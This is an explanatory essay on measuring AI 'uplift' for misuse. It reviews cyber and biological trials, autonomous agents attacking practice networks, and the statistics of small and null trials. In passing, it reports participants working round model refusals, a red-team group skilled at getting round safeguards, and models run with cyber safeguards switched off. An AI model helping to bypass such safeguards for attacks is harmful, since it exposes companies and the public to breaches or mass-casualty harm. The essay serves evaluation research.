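There is little evidence on whether people benefit more from AI with practice. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, but 16 developers are too few to rule out a moderate one. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success, but it is weak evidence because the confidence interval includes both harm and a large benefit. People who were struggling may also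 have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit of using AI more.

One of the trial's leaders argues in an essay for METR that such trials may underestimate what a model could do in the real world, because many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. The essay adds that outside developers may need months to build useful tools around a new model. For estimating what a determined attacker could eventually do, participants' lack of practice is probably a bigger problem than their enthusiasm for a new tool, because an attacker has good reason to keep learning after the novelty wears off.

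### Whether expectation belongs in the result

An attacker would have expectations about AI too. Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between treating behaviour that comes from expectations as a source of error and accepting it as part of realistic use. The right choice depends on the trial's purpose. A team that wants to predict what people would do with a model should keep the effect, provided that participants expect roughly what an attacker would. If the team wants to compare two models' abilities, it should remove the effect, because otherwise a famous model could look more capable than an equally good but unknown one.

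Expectations could also increase risk by leading more people to attempt an attack, which no ordinary uplift trial would detect. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed with or without AI, but the belief that AI helps doubles the number of people who try. The expected number of successful attacks would double, but a trial would correctly show no uplift because everyone in it has already agreed to attempt the task.

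To separate expectation from ability, researchers could randomly give people one of two models and, independently, tell them that it was either the newest model or an older one. These invented average scores show what they might find:

| | Told it is an older model | Told it is the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 52 | 55 |
| Newest model | 60 | 65 |

An ordinary trial, in which everyone knows which model they have, would compare 65 with 52 and report a gain of 13 marks. The four groups show that the better model adds 8 marks when people think it is an older one, and that the flattering description adds 3 marks to the older model. The remaining 2 marks appear only when people have the better model and believe it is better, perhaps because they keep asking it questions for longer. A developer predicting the effect of a public release would want the 13-mark figure, while one comparing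 the models themselves would want something closer to 8.

This design involves deceiving some participants, so it needs ethical approval and an honest explanation afterwards. Participants may also see through the description, so the team should ask them at the end which model they think they had. The team should also record participants' expectations before the work starts. Even a control group can report expectations. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of the coding assistant Copilot with 95 programmers, showed the control group a one-minute demonstration and asked how much faster Copilot would have made them.

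Separating novelty from practice takes a longer trial. After eight weeks, the team could give a random half of the AI users the same model in a new interface, and tell them truthfully that only the appearance had changed. If their scores rose for a week or two and then fell back, the temporary rise would be a novelty effect. A new interface is probably less exciting than a first chatbot, so this test would tend to underestimate the effect of novelty. The team could also give AI to a few people from the control group and test them on the same day as the experienced users. Any lead the experienced users had would be a minimum estimate of their gain from practice, because the newcomers would still benefit from novelty.

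## Uplift trials in cybersecurity

In a cyber uplift trial, participants try to break into computers that researchers have set up, some with an AI system and some without. The target may be a single machine, a set of puzzles or a whole practice network, known as a cyber range. Many trials borrow the format of capture-the-flag contests, in which people prove they have solved a challenge by submitting a piece of text (the flag) hidden inside it. Researchers record which stages each person completes, such as finding a weakness, getting in and gaining full control, and how long each stage takes.

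Cybersecurity uplift trials are much easier to run than wet-lab trials. A challenge takes hours instead of weeks, participants can work from home, and the team can wipe a virtual machine and reuse it. Graders need little judgment when success means finding a flag. Cyber attackers also do most of their work on a computer, so a computer-based test leaves out less of the real task than it would in biology.

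The practice targets are less realistic, however. Usually nobody is defending them, so participants don't have to worry about detection and failed attempts have no consequences. Participants also know that a solution exists, because someone put it there. A real attacker has to choose a victim, stay hidden and turn access into money or damage. *Challenges and solutions in using virtual testbeds to study hacker cognitive constraints*, which draws on five studies of human participants, describes two further practical difficulties. Tasks must vary enough that participants can't apply what they learned on one to the next, and participants must be able to finish them in the time allowed. Meta ran into both problems in an early trial.

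### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 3 405B, a Meta model now several generations old, helped people attack practice machines. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

Each participant first spent an hour attacking one machine with a search engine but no language model, then an hour attacking a second machine with a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3. The team randomized the order of the machines, but the hour with AI always came second. The team divided each attack into four phases and checked participants' reported progress against records of what they had typed.

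| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with Llama 3, compared with the first hour | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase, for phases people reached in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| P value for the difference in phase completion over time | 0.34 | 0.75 |

No novice completed all four phases in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. The data don't demonstrate a benefit, but they don't rule out a useful one, because the 31 novices completed only about one phase each per hour. Meta had scheduled 85 people, but the analysis covers only the 62 who finished both hours, and the other 23 may have differed from them.

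Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But the correlations across participants between time saved and favourable opinions of the model were all below 0.2. As in METR's first developer trial, people's impressions were a poor guide to how much AI had helped them.

### How practice can look like uplift

By the second hour, Meta's participants had attacked one machine and knew the tools better, so they might have improved even if Llama 3 had been useless. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that some sessions overran into people's meetings and that some participants didn't like to interrupt the model while it was writing, both of which could have hidden a benefit.

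Call the effect of AI u and the gain from practice p. If everyone uses AI second, the difference between the two hours is u + p, and nothing in the data separates them. If half the participants use AI first, their difference is u − p, because practice now helps them in the hour without AI. Averaging the two groups cancels p. In this invented example, people complete 1.0 phases in an unaided first hour, AI adds 0.3 and practice adds 0.2:

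| Order | Phases without AI | Phases with AI | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI second | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| AI first | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Meta's novices improved by about 0.23 phases each, so a practice gain of that size would explain the whole result. Experts have less to learn from one more easy machine, which could be why they didn't improve. But it might instead be that AI helped only the novices. Varying the order of the machines doesn't show which explanation is right, since it only balances differences in difficulty.

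Mixing the order of conditions works only if people learn as much from an hour without AI as from an hour with it. If starting with AI taught people enough to add 0.4 phases to their second hour instead of 0.2, the average in the example would fall to 0.2, below the true uplift of 0.3. This could easily happen. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people who worked with a language model on intrusion detection, a defensive task, performed significantly better and reported high learning gains. Meta's fixed order at least avoided this problem, because nobody had used the AI before the unaided hour. Researchers who mix the order can check for unequal learning by comparing the groups in the first hour alone, before anyone has practised, but that comparison is less precise.

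*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) is a study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Twenty-four novices and 24 experts each studied two programs in random order, with AI features available for one of them, chosen at random. Participants used 2024-era models such as GPT-4o and explained in writing how to solve each challenge. Two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8.

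With AI, novices earned about 98% more points per minute (P = 0.03), while experts showed no significant change. Points per minute is hard to interpret here because participants decided when to stop. Someone who earns two points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns six in 80, but understands much less. The novices' higher rate could therefore reflect better understanding, earlier stopping or both. Basque and colleagues also say that novices with AI reached expert levels, because their rates didn't differ significantly from the experts'. With 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

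### RAND's trial for the UK government

The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a larger trial of people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, and the control groups had none. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because different people worked with and without AI, improvement from practice couldn't be mistaken for uplift.

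The main outcome was completion of three attack chains, each a full operation. Most differences between the groups were not significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with more technical skill. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Because of this floor effect, those chains provided little information about uplift.

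The novices' 18-point gain is large enough to matter if it is real, but if about half the participants were novices, its margin of error would be roughly 20 points either way. The margin on the 13-point difference between novices' and technical participants' gains would be almost 30 points, so the trial is weak evidence that novices gain more. Aguirre and colleagues also describe this evidence as limited.

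Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, motivation or both. That is plausible, but if few people reached the later questions, the trial had little chance of finding uplift on them.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed, so the groups are no longer random. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would count only in the AI group and make AI's speed advantage look smaller.

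Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate what novices could do with public chatbots, but it may understate what they could do after removing a model's safeguards.

### Contests and case studies

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure uplift, but it does help explain why assisted people may do badly. Novices often wrote vague requests or kept repeating them in the hope of a better answer, and Tang and colleagues found that poor prompting limited results more often than the models' reasoning did.

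NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest, had a comparison group but no random assignment. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight. Hack The Box, the training company that hosted the contest, reports that the AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.89 times on medium-difficulty tasks and shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams.

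Teams had registered as either AI or human teams, so those that entered with agents may have been more skilled or more committed. The top 5% of the AI teams is also only six teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so no AI team could have solved more. The contest suggests that AI teams can be very effective, but the figure of 3.89 isn't an estimate of what AI would add to an ordinary team.

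*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI agent for almost a year, and compared the novice's results with those of 29 earlier contestants. A single person's success could come from the tool, talent or months of practice.

### What the shortage of public trials prevents

Few randomised trials of cyber attack skills are public, though others may exist but be confidential. Of the 16 uplift studies, across all fields, that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

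The public trials don't show how cyber uplift has changed over time. Meta and RAND used different participants, tasks, time limits and designs, so the change in models is only one possible reason for any difference between their results. There is also little evidence about professional attackers. RAND deliberately studied less skilled people, so the trial evidence on experts comes from the 31 in Meta's study, who used a 2024 model. No public trial has randomly assigned people to use a late-2026 agent, so nobody can say how much a person adds to such an agent when attacking a realistic network.

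### Controls for people who already use AI

Many security professionals already work with AI. Basque and colleagues surveyed 153 reverse engineers. About a third used language models often or always, and another third used them sometimes. The researchers sought people with experience of these models, so the profession as a whole may use them less. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* reports that during a trial, 45 analysts at a security company asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine work.

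Working without AI is artificial for people who already use it in their work, so a trial meant to inform a decision about a new model needs a control group that keeps its usual tools. It is less artificial for novices who don't routinely use AI, so a trial that includes both groups may need a different control condition for each.

### Known solutions and time limits

If the solution to a practice challenge is online, a model may have seen it during training and may reproduce it, making AI seem more capable than it would be on an unfamiliar network. The control group may also find the solution with a search engine, which would shrink the measured uplift, so the net bias could go either way. Meta used two existing machines from Hack The Box and didn't tell participants their names, which made it harder to look up solutions.

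New challenges are the best remedy. Tang and colleagues used 17 challenges that they had prepared with a security firm for the contest and never released. But a challenge stops being new once someone publishes the answer, so a team that wants to test later models on the same challenges has to keep them private.

Time limits cause a different problem, because someone who would have finished five minutes after the deadline gets the same result as someone who would never have finished. The measured uplift can therefore depend on the time limit even if AI speeds everyone up equally. In the next table, the typical person needs two hours without AI and one hour with it. About two thirds of people without AI would need between 54 minutes and four and a half hours.

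| Time limit | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5% | 4.2% | 4 points | 8.9 |
| 1 hour | 19% | 50% | 31 points | 2.6 |
| 8 hours | 96% | 99.5% | 4 points | 1.04 |

AI halves the time in every row, but depending on the time limit, the trial could find anything from a ninefold increase in success to almost none. Researchers should choose a limit close to the time a real attacker would have. A short limit may suit an attack that defenders would quickly notice, but someone searching for weaknesses at home has no deadline. Researchers should also report how many people had finished at each point, so that readers can see how a different limit would have changed the result.

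### Agents that finish the task alone

RAND's participants used AI mainly as a chatbot for advice. An agent can run commands itself, look at the results and decide what to do next. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened only a little, to deal with stuck processes. RAND's participants were given eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges, even with AI.

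RAND published this result in June, four weeks after its report on the human trial. Anyone who read only the first report could have concluded that AI gave novices little help with a complete attack, even though publicly available agents could already carry out the same attacks. The delay is hard to avoid, and models improve in the meantime. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports the AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled in 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial and its publication.

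Sperisen and colleagues changed both the models and how they were used, so their result doesn't show which change mattered more. They could find out by running the 2025 models as agents and giving people the 2026 models as chatbots. They also saw one model use progress that an earlier model had left on a target. Teams that test several agents should reset the target machines between agents, or the later agents will look better than they are.

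Tang and colleagues found something similar in their contest. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second overall, and cost $96.32 to run. The people it outscored also had AI, but not the same agent software.

The newest models can also handle harder targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's most difficult range, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9 also points out that no security team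 was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of how often the model succeeds against that network, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%. Because all 12 runs had the same target, they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against others.

There is also some evidence from real attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a novice who breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. One case is not enough to estimate a success rate, and this attacker made serious mistakes, but it shows that novices can use agents against real companies, not just practice machines.

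### Measuring the person or the agent

On in silico biology tasks, models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, and the same can happen with agents in cyber trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest detecting this with a "synergy ratio", which divides the assisted score by the higher of the unassisted human score and the AI's own score. For example, if people succeed 10% of the time alone and 60% with an agent, the uplift ratio is 6. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time alone, the synergy ratio is 0.75. The human trial would show a large uplift but understate the danger, because a user who started the agent and then did nothing would succeed more often.

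Once an agent does about as well alone as with a typical user, and that user can start it with a simple request, developers should measure the agent first. On RAND's challenges, agents had reached that point by April 2026. Testing an agent takes hours, so a developer can test every model and repeat the test many times on many networks. A small human study is still useful for checking whether novices can install the agent, get past its safeguards and recognise when it has failed. Sperisen and colleagues note that installation may still put some people off, although a chatbot can help them install it.

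Human trials remain necessary where the agent can't finish alone or a skilled person could improve on its work. Tang and colleagues found that some challenges were hard for agents but manageable for people, while others were the reverse. In NeuroGrid, the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges that the best human team completed. An expert who directs an agent might therefore do better than either alone. To test this, researchers should compare experts using the agent with a control condition in which the agent works alone.

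Unassisted human results are also worth keeping because they show how hard the tasks are. Claude Code's success on RAND's challenges would mean much less if nobody knew that people had struggled with them for eight hours.

Both kinds of test need better targets. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag challenges may be close to saturation and want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes testing an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The difference between the two results isolates the effect of the defence.

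When a trial includes active defenders, the uplift depends on both sides' skill and tools. A model might raise an attacker's success rate from 10% to 40% on an undefended network, but only to 15% if the defenders have the same model. The first result is closer to the risk for a small firm that nobody is monitoring, and the second to the risk for a company with a well-equipped security team, so researchers need to describe the defenders as carefully as the attackers.

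## Small trials, combined results and decisions

A trial with a sensible control condition, suitable participants and a realistic test can still be too small to give a clear answer. Education researchers have this problem even though their trials are far larger than most uplift trials.

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 school trials with 1.2 million pupils in total and a median of 2,386 per trial. The median width of the 95% confidence intervals was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 0.12 on either side of the estimate. Sims and colleagues added the EEF's trials up to 2025 and found no appreciable gain in precision. They compare the interval width with the median effect on broad tests, which is 0.10.

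Suppose a programme gets that median result in a trial of typical precision. The interval would run from −0.02 to 0.22. Kraft's scale classes effects below 0.05 as small and those above 0.20 as large, so the result would be consistent with both no effect and a large one.

Ranking two programmes is harder still, because both estimates contain error. If each has a margin of error of 0.12, the difference between them has a margin of 0.12 × √2, or about 0.17. A programme with an estimate of 0.20 therefore can't be reliably distinguished from one with an estimate of 0.05, although these mark the two ends of Kraft's medium range. Sims and colleagues calculate that the median result is indistinguishable from results between the 10th and 70th percentiles.

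These trials are less precise than their size suggests because researchers often assign whole schools to a programme. Pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so each extra pupil adds less new information than a pupil from somewhere else. If N pupils attend schools with m participants each, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between schools, the trial is about as precise as one with this many unrelated pupils:

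N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 2,400 pupils in 60 schools and a ρ of just 0.03, that comes to about 1,100.

The problem persists despite substantial funding. Nevill's *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* reports that the EEF had committed over £110 million to evaluating 190 programmes. Detecting an effect of 0.04, the precision-weighted average in the 141 trials, would require nearly 20,000 pupils, even if their results were statistically independent.

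### Twelve teams and ten people

Teams create the same difficulty in uplift trials. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which 12 teams of three planned a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

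Thirty-six people took part in teams of three, and each team wrote one plan, so the trial produced only 12 results. (In the formula above, m is 3 and ρ is 1, which reduces 36 to 12.) The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (P = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published team scores, is about −1.2 to 0.8.

The upper end is 10% of the scale's range, the gain that Amazon's later rule treated as material, so RAND's trial narrowly failed to rule out a material benefit by that standard. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 1.4 points or more. Cutting the margin of error to 0.4 points would take about 38 teams in each group, or nearly 230 people.

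Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not help with planning a biological attack. The comparison between the groups only weakly supports that conclusion. The scores are better evidence, because no team produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory. But one of the models refused many detailed questions, so the trial is weaker evidence about a version without safeguards. Walsh argued soon afterwards that neither this result nor OpenAI's similar one was conclusive, and the width of the interval supports this view.

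RAND also ran three extra teams with AI. Two had little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting round models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But fewer experts scored that plan, and it didn't go through a discussion stage that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team also seems to have succeeded mainly by reading scientific papers.

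Mouton and colleagues infer that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to AI. Three teams are too few to show which kind of experience matters, but scores varied widely, from 1.98 to 5.11 even among the eight main teams with AI. This variation is why the trial was so imprecise.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was even smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone could try twice.

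| Measure of success | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

The 40-point difference in success rates at the first attempt has a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to 73 points, yet it could be reported more strikingly as AI tripling the success rate. For a one-sided test to reach significance at the 5% level, the AI group would have needed at least four more successes than the control group. Experts also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so the figures don't show what either group could have done without their help.

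Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot, and argue that uplift studies should describe how people use AI instead of pursuing statistical significance. They observed, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT with video kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A team can learn from that with a small sample, but it needs a large one to estimate how much AI changes the risk, and description can't replace that estimate.

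One proposed rule for choosing the sample size is to divide one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the AI group would have 100 people. The reasoning is loose, because how readily people quit doesn't determine how often AI helps them. Even if AI did produce a success in 1% of cases, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no successes. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 300 people.

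### What a null result can rule out

A difference is not statistically significant when the confidence interval around it includes zero. The interval may also include large effects, so a finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't show that there was no uplift.

The school trials show how different the two statements are. About three quarters of the 141 results were not significantly different from zero. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the programme had no effect and that it had a benefit of plausible size. Only 38% of the trials gave reasonable support to no effect, while 23% supported a benefit and 40% were uninformative. So at most about half of the non-significant results were evidence that a programme didn't work.

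For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval matters more than whether the interval includes zero. A developer can state in advance the largest uplift it would tolerate and check whether the whole interval lies below that figure. Equivalence testing is a two-sided version of this check. If the limit were five percentage points, Active Site's primary result would fail, because its interval reached 6.9 points.

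The check requires a large trial when the limit is low. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Active Site's control group, and that AI makes no difference. A trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of five points. Ruling out a gain of one point would take about 9,700 in each group. No laboratory trial will be that large, so developers can't expect trials alone to rule out small gains.

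The Los Alamos results are compatible with a gain of 73 points, the upper end of the interval, but they don't show that o1 was likely to have that effect. The pilot ruled out almost nothing, so the decision has to depend on other evidence. A rule based on the upper end also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, whereas a rule that requires proof of uplift rewards small ones, since they rarely prove anything.

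### Counting, averaging and pooling

Combining trials is an obvious remedy when single trials are too small. The crudest way is to count how many found a benefit. This treats all trials as if they addressed the same question and gives them equal weight, so a trial with ten people at Los Alamos counts as much as one with 153 at Active Site.

Counting significant results to judge whether AI helps can become more misleading as trials accumulate. Suppose that AI helps in each of 11 trials, and that each trial has a 36% chance of detecting this, which was Active Site's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The chance that most of the 11 results are significant is about 17%. With 50 such trials, it falls to about 1%, so a reader relying on the count would be even more confident in the wrong conclusion that AI doesn't help.

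Counting which way each result leans avoids this problem, but the direction can depend on which outcome the reviewer picks. Active Site's AI group was slightly behind on the primary outcome but ahead on four of the five tasks. A tally also doesn't measure the size of any benefit, which a safety threshold usually depends on.

Averaging the trials' results estimates the size of the effect. In the simplest version, analysts weight each trial by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that more precise results count for more. This assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. A random-effects average instead assumes that the true effects differ, and estimates their mean.

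The choice matters a great deal when the trials are as different as those in biology. Active Site's risk ratio for its core sequence was 0.79. The result from Zhang and colleagues' trial of in silico tasks converts to about 3.6. Averaging the two gives:

| Assumption | Average risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trials estimate one true effect | 3.1 | 2.1 to 4.5 |
| The true effects differ | 1.9 | 0.4 to 8.2 |

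In the first row, the in silico trial gets 90% of the weight because its interval is narrower. The second row reflects the uncertainty better, but it still averages AI's effect on answering questions with its effect on growing cells. A biosecurity team couldn't use either figure to predict how AI would affect performance on a particular task. Simpson's criticism of education meta-analyses applies fully here, since the trials differ in their participants and tests as well as in AI's effect.

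Averaging works much better when the trials repeat one design. If six teams ran Active Site's trial with the same tasks, controls and kind of participant, the margin of error on the difference in completion rates would fall from about 8.4 points for one trial to 3.4 for all six combined. If the teams used models from six different dates, however, the result would be an average over those models, and the newest model's effect might be far larger.

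Hong and colleagues combined results in another way, by pooling the five tasks within Active Site's trial. They used a hierarchical model, which treats the effects on different tasks as related but not identical. In a simplified form, such a model estimates the effect on each task as

w × the task's own result + (1 − w) × the average over all tasks

where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²). Here s is the standard error of the task's own result, and τ is how much the true effects vary between tasks. Suppose the AI group did 3 points worse on one task but 5 points better on average. If τ and s are equal, w is one half, and the estimate for that task becomes a gain of 1 point. An imprecise result moves further towards the average than a precise one.

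The trial's model pooled results across tasks and estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The raw risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 because it also drew on results from tasks such as cell culture, on which the AI group did better.

Pooling within a trial avoids most of Simpson's objections, because all five tasks had the same participants, control condition and AI models, but his objection about tests remains. The pooled estimate of 1.42 applies to tasks like the five that the researchers chose, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. That assumption is doubtful for molecular cloning, where the AI models often gave wrong advice. Five tasks are also too few to estimate τ well, so the pooled estimate depends partly on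 assumptions built into the statistical model.

Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but alternative models gave broadly similar pooled results. Of the methods described here, theirs is the most defensible for a single trial. They say the upper limit probably rules out an effect above 2.62 on a typical task, but the effect on a whole workflow could still be larger. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three unrelated steps, it would multiply the rate of succeeding on all three by about 2.9.

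### Missing trials and changing models

Researchers can't combine results that nobody has published. The 141 school trials are unusual because their funders require publication whatever the outcome. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis point out that a search of the wider literature might have found a higher share of informative trials, but only because journals favour striking results.

Uplift researchers have no such rule. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine were public, four were under review, and three will probably stay unpublished.

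In education, the unpublished trials are mostly the disappointing ones, so the published average is too high. In biosecurity, however, a team may keep a result secret because it shows dangerous uplift. Suppose 13 published trials find an average gain of 4 points, and three secret ones find an average of 20. The average over all 16 is 7 points. The usual corrections for publication bias are designed for cases where unimpressive results are missing, so they would lower the published figure of 4 when it is already too low. A developer might equally hide an embarrassing result or publicise a reassuring one, and outsiders can't tell which has happened.

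Changes to the models, some made without notice, also make trials hard to combine. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that, while planning a cyber experiment, the team saw a model start to refuse more requests even though its name hadn't changed. Even if an update reaches everyone at once, as in Active Site's trial, the result reflects a mixture of versions. If participants work at different times, some will have a different treatment from others.

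New models also appear faster than trials can test them. In an essay for METR, one of the Active Site trial's leaders reports that developers launched four frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks developers can run on every model.

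This is a sensible plan, but the evidence would always be somewhat old. If each trial took two months and the analysis another two, the results would describe models that were four months old at publication and ten months old just before the next results came out. The essay limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a closed model. Developers of open-weight models would need their evidence before release.

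The essay also says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. The logistics are simple, but dividing 150 people into three groups instead of two makes the margin of error on each comparison about 22% wider. Giving everyone in the AI group all the models avoids this, but then nobody can tell which model helped.

### Testing a theory or informing a decision

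Sims and colleagues think education researchers often use trials for the wrong purpose. They distinguish experiments that test a theory from those that directly inform a decision.

| | Testing a theory | Informing a decision |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | A prediction | A programme that someone might adopt |
| What matters most | The direction of the effect | Its size in the target population |
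| Participants | Anyone to whom the theory applies | A representative sample |
| Outcome | The best measure of the idea in the theory | Something with real consequences |

In one experiment, some mathematics students learned to explain each step of a proof to themselves. They understood a new proof much better than other students, with an effect size (d) of 0.95. The result supports the theory that self-explanation helps, but it doesn't show that universities should buy this training instead of something else. The research cost about £27,000, compared with around £500,000 for an average Education Endowment Foundation trial.

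Sims and colleagues argue that researchers have largely failed to run good trials of the second kind. The samples are rarely representative and the intervals are too wide. Many studies mix the two purposes. In one, 54 mathematics classes tried worksheets that either mixed different types of problem or grouped problems by type. The test covered exactly what was on the worksheets, which suits a test of a theory, but the researchers emphasised the size of the effect (0.83), as if a school could compare it with the effects of other programmes.

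Most misuse trials are mixtures too. Developers want them to inform release decisions, but the participants are stand-ins, the tasks are proxies, and reports often stress whether an effect was statistically significant. These trials can still inform decisions, but the effect size isn't enough on its own. Someone also has to argue for what a result with these participants and tasks implies about the threat outside the trial.

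Small trials are more useful when they test an explanation. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis give three reasons why a promising school programme might show no clear effect: the idea behind it is wrong, the programme applied the idea badly, or the trial couldn't detect the benefit. Active Site's null result could similarly reflect bad advice, poor use of good advice or a lack of statistical power. An experiment with expert-written plans could help separate the first two. The Los Alamos team's interest in how uplift happens fits this approach, though even testing whether an effect is positive or negative requires more than ten people.

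Sims and colleagues suggest that, for decisions about widely used programmes, researchers should often compare schools that already use a programme with similar schools that don't. School records make this cheap, and in a few checks against randomised trials, the typical bias was only 0.01 to 0.03 standard deviations. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar approach for AI, in which researchers study a product as a company releases it to different users at different times. This could work for office tasks but not for biological attacks, which are too rare to produce useful records.

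### Rare attackers and unequal mistakes

Education research is a poor guide in two respects. First, it focuses on averages, while policy decisions about misuse often depend on rare behaviour, as Paskov and colleagues note.

Suppose that AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 60% for the most capable 2% of people and does nothing for anyone else. The average gain is one percentage point. An AI group the size of Active Site's would include only one or two of the people who benefit, and the margin of error on the average would be about eight times the gain. Even a perfectly precise trial would measure a gain of one point, which sounds harmless. Researchers therefore need to recruit capable people deliberately and report the best results as well as the average. The best results can also mislead, because a larger group will usually contain a better top performer by chance.

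The two fields also differ in the consequences of mistakes. If a school adopts a useless programme, it wastes money, and if it rejects a good one, pupils miss out. These harms may be roughly similar in size. In a misuse trial, a false alarm leads to safeguards that annoy legitimate users or delay a release, while a missed effect could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

If unnecessary safeguards would cost F, and failing to apply necessary ones would cost M, a developer minimises the expected cost by applying them whenever the probability that they are necessary exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If M is 50 times F, that is about 2%. Suppose experts start with a 20% probability that a model provides dangerous uplift, and a trial with a 5% false-alarm rate finds nothing significant:

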